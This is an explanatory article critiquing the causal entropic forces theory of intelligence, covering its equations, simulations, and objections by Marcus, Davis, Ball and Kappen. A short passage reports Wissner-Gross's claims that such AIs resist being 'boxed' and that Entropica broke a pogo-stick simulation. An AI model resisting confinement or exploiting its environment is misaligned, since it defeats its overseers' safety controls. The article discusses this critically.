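# Criticism of Alex Wissner-Gross's causal entropic forces theory of intelligence

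## What Wissner-Gross and Freer claimed

In April 2013, Alex Wissner-Gross, a physicist at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Cameron Freer, a mathematician at the University of Hawaii, published the theory of causal entropic forces, a proposal about the physical basis of intelligence. They proposed that intelligent behaviour arises when a force pushes a system towards states from which many different futures remain open. They wrote an equation for this force, applied it to four simple simulated mechanical systems, and reported behaviour that resembled balancing, tool use and cooperation. Critics soon disputed the behaviour's relevance to intelligence, and some came to doubt that the equation produces it at all.

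Wissner-Gross and Freer set out the theory in *Causal Entropic Forces*, a five-page paper in *Physical Review Letters* dated 19 April 2013. They had previously written a paper together on securities trading, "Relativistic statistical arbitrage" (2010).

Wissner-Gross and Freer started from scattered hints that intelligence and entropy are related. Cosmologists had used entropy production as a proxy for the presence of intelligent observers when predicting the properties of the universe. Programs for the board game Go had begun to beat human opponents using what the two described as a strategy of maximising the game states still open to them. They wrote that nobody had yet established a formal physical relationship between intelligence and entropy maximisation, and they offered theirs as "a first step".

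### Entropy and entropic forces

In an account of the paper, the science writer Philip Ball (2013) preferred to describe entropy as the number of equivalent states a system can adopt, rather than as disorder, the common description. Gas molecules in a box have vastly more ways to spread throughout it than to crowd into one corner, so the spread-out gas has the higher entropy. The molecules could gather in the corner by chance, but there are so few ways for this to happen that nobody ever sees it.

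Entropy is S = −kB Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each detailed arrangement (a "microstate"), the sum runs over all microstates, ln is the natural logarithm, and kB is Boltzmann's constant, which sets the units. When N microstates are equally likely, entropy equals kB ln N, so it increases with the number of microstates.

Differences in entropy can produce a force. A long, floppy molecule, such as those in rubber, can take very few shapes when pulled straight and an enormous number when coiled. Random thermal motion therefore tends to coil it, and a person holding the two ends would feel a pull. Physicists write this entropic force as F = T ∇S, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and ∇S, the gradient of the entropy, gives the direction in which entropy rises fastest and how steeply it rises. The force arises because some overall conditions ("macrostates") contain more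 microstates than others, and it doesn't require the ends of the molecule to attract each other.

### From states to paths

Wissner-Gross and Freer kept this recipe and changed what they counted. In ordinary statistical physics a microstate is a snapshot: where everything is at one instant, and how fast it is moving. In their version a microstate is a whole path, the complete history that the system would trace from now until a fixed future time. They then put all the paths that begin in the same present state into one macrostate. The entropy of that macrostate measures how varied the system's possible futures are, given where it is now. They called it the causal path entropy:

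Sc(X, τ) = −kB Σ Pr(path | present state) ln Pr(path | present state)

X is the macrostate, which amounts to the present state of the system. The time horizon τ is how far ahead the paths run. Pr(path | present state) is the probability that the system follows a particular path, given where it starts, after averaging over everything the environment might do in the meantime. (Paths form a continuum, so the authors write an integral over paths where the line above has a sum.)

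Suppose a particle could follow eight equally likely paths from one position. Its causal path entropy there, in units of kB, is ln 8, or about 2.08. From a second position it has two equally likely paths, which gives about 0.69. From a third it also has two paths but takes one of them nine times in ten, which gives about 0.33. The entropy is therefore higher when the particle has more possible paths and when those paths are closer to equally likely.

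The causal entropic force follows by analogy with the ordinary one:

F(X₀, τ) = Tc ∇Sc(X, τ), evaluated at X = X₀

X₀ is the system's present state, and the gradient ∇ compares it with neighbouring states. The causal path temperature Tc sets how strongly the force drives the system towards states with more varied futures. It is a free parameter of the theory, not a temperature that a thermometer could measure. After describing the system and its surroundings, a modeller has only Tc and τ left to choose.

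Earlier physicists had also defined entropies over paths, but generally to describe a system's large-scale behavior. Wissner-Gross and Freer argued that because their entropy depends only on the present state, they could treat its gradient as a real force on the individual moving parts and compute where those parts would go next.

They listed three cases in which the force vanishes:

- The dynamics are the same everywhere (translational symmetry). Futures are then equally varied from every position, and there is no gradient to climb.
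- The time horizon shrinks to zero, which leaves no time for paths to diverge.
- The system and its environment are both deterministic. Each state then has exactly one future, with probability 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

So the theory needs some randomness, and it needs something, such as a wall, that makes one place different from another. For the simulations the authors supplied both. They confined each system to an allowed region and gave any path that left the region a probability of zero. They also attached the parts they wanted to push to a heat reservoir, an idealised source of thermal jostling at temperature Tr, which gave those parts a fresh random kick at short, regular intervals. From these assumptions they derived a working formula:

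Fj(X₀, τ) = −(2Tc/Tr) Σ fj(0) Pr(path | present state) ln Pr(path | present state)

The label j marks the part the force acts on, and fj(0) is the first random kick to that part along a given path. Wissner-Gross and Freer read the formula as an average of short-term directions, each weighted by the diversity of the long-term paths it makes reachable. If kicks to the left open up more varied futures than kicks to the right, the force points left. The diversity covers every moving part of the system, including those the force doesn't act on, so the force on one disk can depend on where the other disks might end up.

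### The four simulations

In the simplest demonstration, the causal entropic force acted on a particle in a two-dimensional box, affecting its motion in both directions. The particle moved to the centre and stayed near it. Wissner-Gross and Freer attributed this to the centre being the point farthest from the walls, which gives a particle jostled at random the widest range of paths. They contrasted this with ordinary diffusion from the same starting point, in which the particle's average position drifts towards the middle while its most likely position stays where it began.

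The next system was a cart with a pole hinged to it, a standard exercise in control engineering and a common model of walking on two legs. The pole began by hanging straight down, and the force acted only on the cart. The cart moved back and forth until the pole swung up, then kept it balanced upright, with small wobbles that Wissner-Gross and Freer likened to the way people sway when they stand. They reasoned that from the upright position, the cart can send the pole to any other angle using little energy. A whirling pole would also visit every angle, but it would keep turning in one direction, which narrows the range of its possible angular momenta (roughly, how fast and which way it spins). Earlier researchers had shown that random noise can help steady an inverted pendulum. Wissner-Gross and Freer regarded the swing-up as an advance on that because it resulted from the prospect of future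 noise.

The remaining two systems imitated tests that researchers give to animals. The tool-use puzzle was modelled on experiments with chimpanzees and crows. A large disk stood for the animal, a small loose disk nearby was the potential tool, and a second small disk, the object of interest, sat inside a tube too narrow for the large disk to enter. The force acted on the large disk, which struck the loose disk and sent it into the tube, where it knocked out the disk inside. The large disk could then collide with the freed disk directly, in what Wissner-Gross and Freer called "a sort of 'play'". Freeing the disk added to the variety of futures because it could then move about and be moved by other things.

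Wissner-Gross and Freer based the cooperation puzzle on experiments in which two chimpanzees, rooks or elephants must pull both ends of a rope together to bring an object within reach. Two disks represented the animals. Each sat in its own compartment with a lightweight "handle" disk, and a string joined the two handles. The string ran around a horizontal bar that could move up and down and carried a target disk, which was out of reach at first. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag so that pulling both ends at once drew the target down much harder than pulling one end or pulling the two at different times. They also started the animal disks from unequal positions, so that a badly timed push would drag the string away from one of them. They computed the causal entropic force on each animal disk independently. The two disks first lined up with each other and then pushed down on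 the handles in tandem, and the target descended to where both could collide with it. Wissner-Gross and Freer explained this result as they had the tool-use puzzle, by arguing that an accessible target gives access to more varied paths.

Wissner-Gross and Freer believed these to be the first cases of a simple physical process completing standard tests of animal cognition. They also reported that two conditions had to hold for anything interesting to happen in any of the four systems. The characteristic energy of the forcing, kB times Tc, had to exceed the energy of the system's own dynamics, which for the cart and pole is the energy needed to lift the hanging pole. The time horizon also had to be longer than the system's natural timescale, which for the cart and pole is the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle under gravity.

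### The case for the theory

Much of the theory's appeal is that nobody has to specify a goal. An engineer who wants a cart to balance a pole normally specifies that upright is good and fallen is bad, but Wissner-Gross and Freer specified neither. Wissner-Gross told Inside Science, in *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), published the same day as the paper, that the software behind the simulations "actually self-determines what its own objective is." He said that essentially every other kind of artificial intelligence needs someone to state a goal.

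Wissner-Gross and Freer could also point to the range of behavior they attributed to one equation with the same two parameters. It included a particle staying in the middle of a box and two disks working a string, which seem to have little in common.

The force need not be a new force of nature. As Ball noted, there is no real reason why particles should obey it, and the researchers simply imposed it. They suggested that an agent might estimate the force. The agent would learn a model of its world, use the model to generate a large random sample of possible futures, and act in the direction that leads to the most varied ones. Such an agent would be ready for many kinds of change, which could help it survive, and natural selection might then favour this behaviour. In this Darwinian picture, agents compete to "consume future histories", much as living things compete for material resources.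 How well an agent fares depends on how strongly it acts on its estimates (Tc) and how far ahead it can anticipate (τ).

The theory must also account for ordinary goals, such as winning a chess game, even though winning ends the game. In his November 2013 talk *An equation for intelligence*, which TED featured as *A new equation for intelligence*, Wissner-Gross treated goals as bottlenecks. A traveller goes through a narrow tunnel to reach the many places on the other side, and an investor ties up money now to have more to use later. He argued that a drive to increase long-term freedom of action will likewise produce short-term goal-seeking.

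### The claims made around the paper

The published wording is fairly guarded. Wissner-Gross and Freer's earlier conference abstract, *A Thermodynamic Model for Behavioral Intelligence*, offered "a simple, but general" model, which became a "potentially general thermodynamic model of adaptive behavior" in the journal. Their strongest claim there raised the possibility of building a "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour on such forces. They also added a paragraph on wider relevance, ranging from a new physical definition of wealth to a refinement of arguments in cosmology.

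Wissner-Gross went further in interviews. "We basically view this as a grand unified theory of intelligence," he told Inside Science, though he acknowledged this sounded "perhaps impossibly ambitious". He also said a company he had founded was exploring commercial uses in robotics, economics and defence.

Entropica is the name of both the simulation software and the start-up that Wissner-Gross set up around it. He lists a provisional patent application for a "Causal entropy engine" from 2012, before the paper was published. A promotional video for Entropica circulated in the spring of 2013, and IEEE Spectrum's *Video Friday* quoted its list of the software's abilities, which included walking upright, making useful social introductions and earning money by trading stocks, "all without being told to do so".

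Wissner-Gross played a video of this kind during the November talk, with many examples beyond the four systems in the paper. In the video, Entropica played Pong against itself and kept a social network connected while friends drifted apart. It also directed a fleet of ships that found the Panama Canal and spread from the Atlantic to the Pacific. When trading a simulated stock whose price moved within a range, it arrived at a strategy of buying low and selling high, and its assets grew exponentially. The narrator suggested a use for nearly every scene: humanoid robots for the balancing, manufacturing and agriculture for the tool use, "autonomous defense" and logistics for the ships, and finance and insurance for the stock. Wissner-Gross introduced the equation as probably the closest thing he had seen to "an E=mc2 for intelligence."

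In an interview for io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross also suggested that intelligence may emerge from the attempt to take control of "all possible futures", whereas in the familiar story a machine first becomes very intelligent and then decides to take over the world. It would follow, he said, that artificial intelligences may be "fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", meaning confined for safety. He gave the example of an early version of the balancing experiment, with a pogo stick, in which Entropica found a pattern of pushing up and down that broke the simulation. When io9 asked how friendly such a superintelligence would be, he replied that "we don't yet have a universal answer to that", and pointed out that the disks in the string puzzle had cooperated.

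## Marcus and Davis's objections and the replies to them

The scientists quoted in the first news stories were mostly intrigued. Simon DeDeo, who studied biological and social systems at the Santa Fe Institute, told Inside Science that the paper was "provocative" and "not science as usual". He thought it would be interesting to check whether Wikipedia, treated as a system, behaves in the way the paper describes. The computer scientist Jeff Clune wanted to understand the mechanism behind "some impressive results". He also had reservations, which he suggested might come from differences in jargon between fields. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was warmer. Monroe (2013), in *Model Suggests Link between Intelligence and Entropy*, a news story for the American Physical Society, quoted his view that the paper offers an "intriguing new insight into the physics of intelligence". (Tegmark had no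 part in the work, though Wissner-Gross and Freer thank him in the paper for helpful discussions.)

On 6 May 2013, seventeen days after the paper's publication, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a much harsher response in The New Yorker. Its title, "A Grand Unified Theory of Everything", echoes Wissner-Gross's "grand unified theory of intelligence". Marcus and Davis wrote that he was "essentially promising a television set that walks your dog". They attacked the physics, the choice of demonstrations, the idea that intelligence means keeping options open, the ambition to cover every kind of task with one principle, and the lack of evidence that the method works as AI.

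### "Make-believe" physics

Marcus and Davis called the physics "make-believe". A real cart doesn't shuffle back and forth until its pole stands upright, and a real gas particle doesn't settle in the middle of its box.

Nobody in the dispute denied this, and Monroe had already written that no known fundamental law makes systems obey the force. Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) called the models "descriptive rather than explanatory" and found no evidence in them that such a force exists. Wissner-Gross told Monroe that the formulation is not a literal model of how intelligence developed, but that it points towards a "general thermodynamic picture of what intelligent behavior is".

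An ordinary entropic force has a mechanism, but a causal entropic force has none. Monroe gives the example of a piston between a compartment full of gas and a nearly empty one. The piston moves towards the empty side, raising total entropy, because molecules are hitting it now. No such present force acts on a cart because of the paths it might follow over the next ten seconds. A reader in *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued similarly that under the second law of thermodynamics entropy tends to rise for statistical reasons, which is very different from a system seeking out a high-entropy state to solve a problem.

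The fullest defence came from Philip Ball, whose account of the work Marcus and Davis had quoted. He protested at their criticisms, then set out a more divided view in a blog post of 16 May, *Stuck in the middle again* (Ball, 2013). He argued that physicists have a long and healthy habit of asking what would happen if a different rule governed a system. Cosmologists and string theorists do this especially often, and it helps physicists work out which features of a phenomenon are essential. Ball also thought the question was well motivated in this case, since quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and matter, already calculates how photons travel with a kind of sum over all possible paths, and some physicists, including Edwin Jaynes, have proposed that systems out of equilibrium produce entropy as fast as possible. He therefore rejected Davis's view that the paper hardly belonged in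 a physics journal.

This is a good defence of publishing the paper, but it gives no reason to believe the force exists. Physicists trust the sum over paths because its results match experiments, and the causal entropic force has no such experimental support. The comparison with entropy production is weaker still, because causal path entropy measures how varied the possible paths are, not how much entropy a system generates along them. Ball had also conceded in his original account that nobody has rigorously proved the entropy production principle.

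A commenter on that account offered a closer physical parallel. Under ordinary diffusion, a particle between two walls eventually becomes equally likely to be anywhere, so it spends half its time in the middle half of the space. Under a "maximal entropy random walk", which treats all long paths as equally likely, it spends about 82% of its time there. A quantum particle in its lowest energy state has the same distribution. A physical system can therefore favour the centre of a box, but it does so without looking ahead, and the parallel does not explain the cart or tool examples.

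The objection is much weaker if the equation is a rule for agents, not a law for particles. Unlike a cart, an animal can anticipate what might happen, and Wissner-Gross and Freer did have in mind agents that look ahead. But this reading assumes a great deal. As Inside Science noted, the system must process information and predict its future histories very quickly. An animal that can do that already has much of what people mean by intelligence, and the equation only determines how it uses its predictions. Four years later, *How Life and Death Spring From Disorder* (2017), a Quanta Magazine article, pointed out that the simulated agents are given some information about the future and that living things generally aren't. Wissner-Gross said then that he was still working on "a practical, biologically plausible, mechanism for causal entropic forces."

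### Handpicked cases

Marcus and Davis also objected that the demonstrations were handpicked toy problems, in which the set-up determines whether the right behaviour emerges. The paper partly supports this objection. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the particle and the cart as illustrations. They chose the other two systems because tool use and cooperation belong to the human "cognitive niche", a set of mental abilities that, on one theory, evolved because they let people adapt faster than natural selection would allow. They also tuned the physical details of the string puzzle. They report only four systems, all successful, so it is unclear how many other arrangements would have failed.

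Part of this objection can fairly be answered by pointing out that researchers who study animals also design their equipment around the behavior they want to test. A rope-pulling task tests cooperation only because someone built it so that one chimpanzee can't manage alone. If Wissner-Gross and Freer built a world in which cooperation is useful, and the force then produced the cooperative solution, it wasn't cheating to design the world that way.

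But that doesn't settle what the behaviour means. A reader in *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* suspected that Wissner-Gross and Freer ran the simulation, saw where the disks ended up, and only then called them a hand, a tool and a piece of food. This is a little unfair, since they based the layout on earlier experiments with chimpanzees and crows. The word "food" is still questionable, because a crow pokes at a tube to get what it wants from inside, while the large disk would knock out anything that could then move around, edible or not.

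Marcus and Davis concluded that the approach gives a programmer no general way to make a system do what the programmer intends. Wissner-Gross had presented the absence of a goal as an advantage, but it also means that a programmer who wants a particular result has to rearrange the world until the most open-ended behaviour is the desired one. His own story of the pogo stick, in which Entropica broke the simulation, is an example of the most open-ended behaviour differing from the desired one. The same LessWrong reader argued that if a real creature were doing this, its intelligence would lie at least as much in choosing what to maximise as in maximising it.

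The objection seems right about the evidence. If the simulations are correct, four chosen cases can show that the rule sometimes leads to interesting behaviour, but not how often it does.

### Grapes and marriage

Marcus and Davis argued that intelligent behaviour often closes off future options. They gave the example of apes, which prefer grapes to cucumbers and, when offered both, take the grape rather than keep their options open. They also cited marriage, in which people deliberately give up options and nobody thinks them stupid for it.

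The objection as stated is too hasty, because causal path entropy counts paths up to the time horizon, not the choices available now, and an ape that never chose a fruit would eventually starve. The natural defence of the theory is the traveller's tunnel from Wissner-Gross's November 2013 talk, although he didn't present it as an answer to Marcus and Davis. Marriage may be a tunnel of this kind.

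Suppose, as a made-up example, that a single person's life can go in four equally likely ways each year. Marriage reduces that to two ways a year for the first five years, then raises it to six because of a shared income and a family. Over ten years, the single person has about 1.05 million possible paths and the married person about 250,000, so causal path entropy favours staying single. Over twenty years, the single person has about 1.1 trillion and the married person about 15 trillion, so it favours marriage. The change comes between thirteen and fourteen years. If marriage only restored the original four ways a year after the first five years, causal path entropy would favour staying single over any period.

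A longer horizon can therefore reconcile the theory with the marriage example, but so far only because someone can choose a horizon and other numbers that give the right answer. Wissner-Gross and Freer say only that the horizon must be longer than the system's own timescale, which is hard to determine for a marriage. The theory would have real content if a researcher first estimated a person's horizon from one set of decisions, such as saving or studying, and then used the same horizon to predict others. For example, the theory would predict that someone who marries because of a twenty-year horizon won't turn down a course of study that pays off in fifteen. Wissner-Gross and Freer tested nothing like this, as their agents were disks, a particle and a cart.

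Some choices close every future the chooser has, as when a parent dies to save a child. The theory can still account for this, because the entropy covers every moving part of the system. If the system includes the child, the sacrifice may open more paths than it closes. But somebody has to decide who belongs in the system, and that decision can also be made after the behaviour is known.

Grapes are a harder case for the theory than marriage. If a well-fed ape in a zoo has the same 1,000 equally likely futures whichever fruit it eats, its causal path entropy is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, in units of Boltzmann's constant, either way. The entropy has no gradient, so there is no causal entropic force, yet the ape takes the grape. A longer horizon doesn't help so long as the two sets of futures stay equally varied, because the formula contains only the probabilities of paths. Replacing every pleasant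 future with an equally probable miserable one would leave the entropy unchanged. A defender could say that grapes contain more sugar, and that more energy means more futures. That may well help explain why apes evolved a taste for grapes, but it doesn't mean the ape in the zoo is maximising its futures when it chooses one.

The other way to save the theory is to count only the futures that the ape cares about as options. The theory then clearly predicts that the ape will choose the grape. But someone has to specify which futures matter, and that specification is a goal, which Wissner-Gross said his software did not need.

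Wissner-Gross came close to making this change himself. In the paper, he and Freer described successful Go programs as maximising the game states still open to them. A week later, he told io9 that for these programs the best move is the one that "preserves the greatest fraction of possible wins". These two rules can favour different moves. Suppose one move leaves 1,000 equally likely continuations, of which 400 are wins, and another leaves 200, of which 150 are wins. A player who wants open futures picks the first move, since ln 1,000 is larger than ln 200, while a player who wants the greatest fraction of wins picks the second, by 75% to 40%. The second player has the goal of winning, which the rules of Go supply.

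The theory can accommodate the examples, but each way of doing so weakens it. Choosing the time horizon case by case lets it fit almost any sacrifice, while specifying which futures matter turns it into the familiar idea that agents try to get what they value. This leaves the more modest claim that an agent does well to keep its options open when it doesn't yet know what it will need. Marcus and Davis could accept that claim and still deny that intelligence consists of keeping options open.

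### One principle for chess, language and trading

Marcus and Davis doubted that a single principle could cover tasks as different as playing chess, using language and trading stocks. They thought progress in AI came from deep analysis of particular problems.

Chess illustrates a possible reason for Marcus and Davis's concern. Wissner-Gross told io9 that good players of chess and Go "try to preserve as much freedom of action as possible". This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it fails at the end of the game. Checkmate leaves exactly one continuation, so the causal path entropy drops to zero. A program that counted only the futures on the board would put off winning for as long as it could. To make it play to win, a programmer would have to add something beyond the board, such as prize money or the next round of a tournament, which is the sort of problem-specific work that Marcus and Davis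 had in mind.

Wissner-Gross told Monroe that he had also reproduced grammar-driven language, which the psychologist Steven Pinker groups with tool use and cooperation as characteristic of the cognitive niche. The published record contains little about language, and the paper's abstract mentions only tool use and cooperation.

The best reply is that a general objective doesn't have to be a complete method. Wissner-Gross and Freer's agent would learn a model of each world it entered. That model would contain the details of chess or grammar, and the objective would stay the same. This reply is coherent, but it leaves most of the difficulty in learning the model, and the paper offers nothing new on how to do that.

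Davis suggested to Ball that the two sides were partly judging by different standards. Physicists may like a compact equation whose results look like a rough first approximation of intelligence. Marcus, a psychologist, and Davis, an AI researcher, wanted theories with state-of-the-art explanatory or computational power. "We care very little about parsimony," Davis wrote, adding that useful psychological theories and useful AI programs seldom have much of it. Ball agreed. These different standards explain much of the disagreement, but they don't excuse Wissner-Gross, because he was offering his equation to AI researchers and investors as well as to physicists. Later AI systems may have weakened the claim that intelligence needs problem-by-problem analysis, but in 2013 he had not shown that his principle could replace such analysis.

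### Competing with existing AI

Marcus and Davis's last complaint was that nothing showed the method was competitive with existing AI. This was hard to answer. Engineers had been balancing poles on carts for decades, and Wissner-Gross and Freer's paper gave no figures for comparing their method with a standard controller on speed, reliability or the amount of computation needed. They did promise to make their simulation software available for others to explore.

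Ball had the same doubts after watching the promotional video. He asked, did Entropica really "make money", or just do reasonably well in a simple simulation of a stock market? He also asked what applications the tool-use results could possibly have in agriculture. He allowed that Wissner-Gross might have more concrete results that he was not disclosing. The simulated stock in Wissner-Gross's later talk stayed within a range, which makes it about as easy as possible to buy low and sell high.

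The idea was also less new than some of the coverage implied. Monroe noted that computer scientists had already used a version of causal entropy to guide algorithms that adapt to changing information. A contributor to *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* wrote that a group of researchers, including the contributor and most notably Daniel Polani, had spent many years studying an "essentially identical concept" called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence the states it later reaches. The contributor welcomed the newcomers "to the party" but was somewhat critical of their unfamiliarity with the earlier work. If the two concepts are that similar, empowerment was an obvious method to compare Entropica with.

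### Ball's second thoughts

After seeing the video, Ball thought he might have protested "too hastily". He still found the paper interesting and "quite soberly presented", but he now believed that Marcus and Davis were mainly criticizing what Wissner-Gross had been saying outside the paper, especially in the video, which he found "rather over the top". The video shows the disks alongside real animals using tools and cooperating, and Ball thought this started to imply that the model explains the animals' behavior.

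Ball was less sure than Marcus and Davis that Wissner-Gross meant to explain real intelligence. He suggested that Wissner-Gross might be offering a simple framework, much like the simple biomechanical models that can produce something that looks like walking. But in an e-mail quoted in the New Yorker article, Wissner-Gross presented causal entropic forces as a "new biophysical model for explaining sophisticated intelligent behavior in human and nonhuman animals". Ball thought this could be read either way and advised more careful phrasing, though the word "explaining" favors Marcus and Davis's reading.

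Ball was also somewhat generous to the paper in calling it "modest and largely silent" about real intelligence and about uses in AI. Wissner-Gross and Freer did hedge, but they also proposed the "potentially universal" model and claimed a first in animal cognition tests. The publicity enlarged claims they had already made more cautiously in the paper.

Ball didn't think any of this was a very big deal. As an investor, he would have been unimpressed by the lack of evidence, but he thought the promotion was far milder than the hype around some big science projects. He did think it might be a sign of a wider problem, that scientific work can no longer stand on its own merits and has to produce a start-up right away. He wrote that Entropica's success would depend on whether it could deal with real problems, and that until then the work was "no more and no less than an interesting bit of exploratory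 physics."

Wissner-Gross does not appear to have published a direct reply to Marcus and Davis. In a talk that November, he restated the theory and added new examples. In March 2014, Sarah Vukalovic quoted his short version of the theory, "intelligence doesn't like to get trapped," in The Key Reporter, a Phi Beta Kappa publication.

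## Whether the equation produces the behaviour shown

Marcus, Davis and Ball argued about what the four simulations meant, but took for granted that the equation had produced the behaviour. That December, Hilbert Kappen (2013), who works on neurophysics at Radboud University in Nijmegen, challenged this assumption in *Comment*. He argued that the causal entropic force is exactly zero for systems like the four in the paper.

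### Why the force might be zero

Kappen's argument applies to first-order Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and chance. Wissner-Gross and Freer use such a process in their derivation, where they multiply the probabilities of successive steps to get the probability of a whole path.

In any process of this kind, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies that the separate steps add. Three tosses of a fair coin have three bits of entropy because each toss adds one. (A bit is the entropy of one fair toss, or ln 2 in the units used earlier.) In symbols:

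S(x₀) = s(x₀) + average of s(x₁) + average of s(x₂) + …

Here x₀ is the present state, s(x) is the entropy of the next step when the system is in state x, and each average is over the states the system might have reached by then. The starting point can therefore affect the total only if the next step is more uncertain from some states than from others.

According to Kappen, the simulated systems don't meet this condition. At each step the system's own forces carry it to some predictable place, and a random kick drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) scatters it around that place. For a single noisy quantity, the entropy of the step is

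s = ½ ln(2πν) + ½

where ν is the variance of the kick. The predictable part of the motion doesn't appear. Gravity can change where a pole is likely to go next, but not how uncertain the step is. If the noise is state-independent, meaning that ν is the same wherever the system is, then ten steps from the centre of a box add exactly as much entropy as ten steps from a corner. The causal path entropy has no gradient, so there is no force. Kappen's version also covers systems in which the noise reaches only some of the moving parts, as it does in the paper.

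The paper's working formula also gives zero net force. In this formula, the weight on each path's first kick depends only on the path's probability. If the noise is Gaussian and does not depend on the state, a kick to the left is exactly as likely as an equally strong kick to the right, whatever kicks follow. Every path therefore has a partner with the same probability and the opposite first kick, and their contributions to the force cancel.

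Kappen's general point also appears in work on the free-energy principle, a separate theory of how brains and other systems behave. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) and *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) both state that, for a given starting state, "the amplitude of random fluctuations determines the entropy of paths". The second paper explicitly assumes that this amplitude is the same in every state.

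Wissner-Gross and Freer listed three cases in which their force vanishes. Kappen's result would add a fourth case, which would include all four of their simulations.

Kappen also considered whether the theory works better in continuous time. As the steps get shorter, the variance of each kick shrinks towards zero and its logarithm falls without limit, so the path entropy diverges. A common remedy is to use a relative entropy, which compares the process with a reference process that has the same noise but different predictable motion. In one dimension, this is half the average squared difference between the two predictable motions, divided by the noise variance and added up over time. Control theorists use the same quantity as a penalty for steering a system.

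This relative entropy is finite and can vary with the starting state, so its gradient might produce a force. But the force depends on the choice of reference. If the reference is the process itself, the relative entropy is zero everywhere and the force vanishes again. Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify a reference process, so Kappen called their description incomplete in continuous time. This point is less damaging than his other one, because their working formula uses discrete steps.

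### What happens at the walls

Kappen allowed two exceptions. The first is a wall that absorbs whatever hits it. Some of the probability then disappears, so the entropy can depend on the starting point even when the noise doesn't.

A made-up example shows how much depends on this. A walker stands on one of five cells in a row, with a wall at each end, and tosses a fair coin twice, stepping left on tails and right on heads. Suppose first that the walker stays put when a step would hit a wall. Each toss still has two distinct outcomes, so there are four equally likely paths from any cell, giving an entropy of 2 bits.

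Now suppose that a walker at a wall can only step inward. From cell 1, the first step is certain and the second is random, which gives 1 bit. From cell 2, the first step is random and gives 1 bit. The second step gives another bit if the walker moved to cell 3 and nothing if it moved to cell 1, so the total averages 1.5 bits. From cell 3, both steps are random, which gives 2 bits.

| Starting cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
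|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker bumps into the wall and stays (bits) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Walker at a wall can only step inward (bits) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The first rule produces no force, while the second produces a force towards the centre, like the one in the paper's particle in a box. The coin is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the rules treat the walls.

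Wissner-Gross and Freer seem at first to favour a rule of the second kind, because they give zero probability to any path that leaves the allowed region. Suppose they delete such paths and leave the other probabilities unchanged. Three of the four paths from cell 2 then survive, each contributing half a bit, and the five cells again have 1, 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 bits. The working formula also gives an inward push, because from cell 2 a first step to the right leaves two surviving paths and a first step to the left leaves only one.

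However, Kappen writes that the collisions with the walls are explicitly elastic in all the examples, so a particle bounces off without losing energy. The five-page paper doesn't describe them that way, so he was presumably relying on its supplementary material. With elastic walls, no path leaves the region, so there are no paths to delete. Kappen treats each bouncing path as the mirror image of one that would have gone straight on, which leaves the entropy unchanged.

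That argument holds only if the record of a path shows whether the particle bounced. A particle that has bounced and one that hasn't can reach the same position, but with different velocities. If a program recorded only the position after each step, it would count the two paths as one, and a particle starting right at a wall would have one bit less entropy in its first step than a particle far from any wall. Since the paper defines paths by both position and momentum, Kappen seems to be right about the theory as written.

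Absorbing walls would restore the force, but the original explanation for it would still fail. Kappen noted that the behaviour would then be "entirely the result of the interaction of the system with the walls". This is a reasonable account of a particle that keeps to the middle of a box, but an odd one of a balanced pole, which Wissner-Gross and Freer explained by how easily the cart could swing it to other angles.

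The second exception is a system that is only partly observable. If the recorded path leaves out some of the moving parts, the recorded state no longer determines the probabilities of the next one, and the entropies no longer add up step by step. Kappen thought this might explain the tool-use and cooperation puzzles, though not the particle or the pole. It probably doesn't explain the puzzles either, because Wissner-Gross and Freer state that they measure path diversity over all the system's moving parts.

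### What the software may have measured

The pole swung up in the published simulation, so the software presumably computed a nonzero value. It may have measured how far the possible futures spread out rather than the entropy of whole paths.

In a made-up, simplified model of a pole, any small disturbance doubles at each step when the pole is upright and halves when it is hanging down. After three random kicks, each with a variance of 1, the final position has a variance of 16 + 4 + 1 = 21 for the upright pole and 1/16 + 1/4 + 1, or about 1.3, for the hanging pole. The entropy of the end point is exactly 2 bits higher for the upright pole, but the entropy of the whole path is the same for both, because each kick adds the same amount. A program that measured the diversity of end points would therefore favour the upright pole, and a program that calculated the paper's entropy exactly would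 not.

Wissner-Gross and Freer put the details of their calculation in the supplementary material, along with control experiments and films. Later attempts to use the theory give some indirect evidence of what a working calculation looks like.

The most informative study is by Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza, physicists then at the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization. *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour* (2017) uses the causal entropic force to model crowds of agents, starting from the same path entropy but approximating it. Each agent generates a set of hypothetical random walks from its current position. In place of each walk's probability, the model uses its size, calculated from its radius of gyration (roughly, how far the points on the walk lie from their average position). It then weights the walk's first kick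 by the logarithm of its size relative to the average. If walks that begin with a kick to the right tend to be larger, the agent moves right.

*Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents* (Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza, 2019) explains why this works. Walks near an obstacle are likely to be compact, while walks in empty areas can be more elongated, so the agent can tell from their shape where the open space is.

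This approximation gives the agents a force, but it also changes what they maximise. The noise in the hypothetical walks is state-independent, so the probability of a walk depends on its random kicks and not on how much ground it covers. Two walks with equally likely kicks can cover very different amounts of ground if one of them runs into a neighbour. The agents respond to the spread of their possible futures, but the force in the equation they supposedly follow depends on the entropy of paths.

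*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) interprets the theory differently, assigning equal probability to every available future path. The entropy is then the logarithm of the number of paths, and walls matter whenever they reduce that number. The five-cell walker that can only step inward at a wall has 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2 paths from the five cells, so the force points to the centre. But the published definition doesn't make the paths equally likely. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, relate empowerment to a later "kicked" variant, in which an action by the agent kicks the system at the start of each trajectory.

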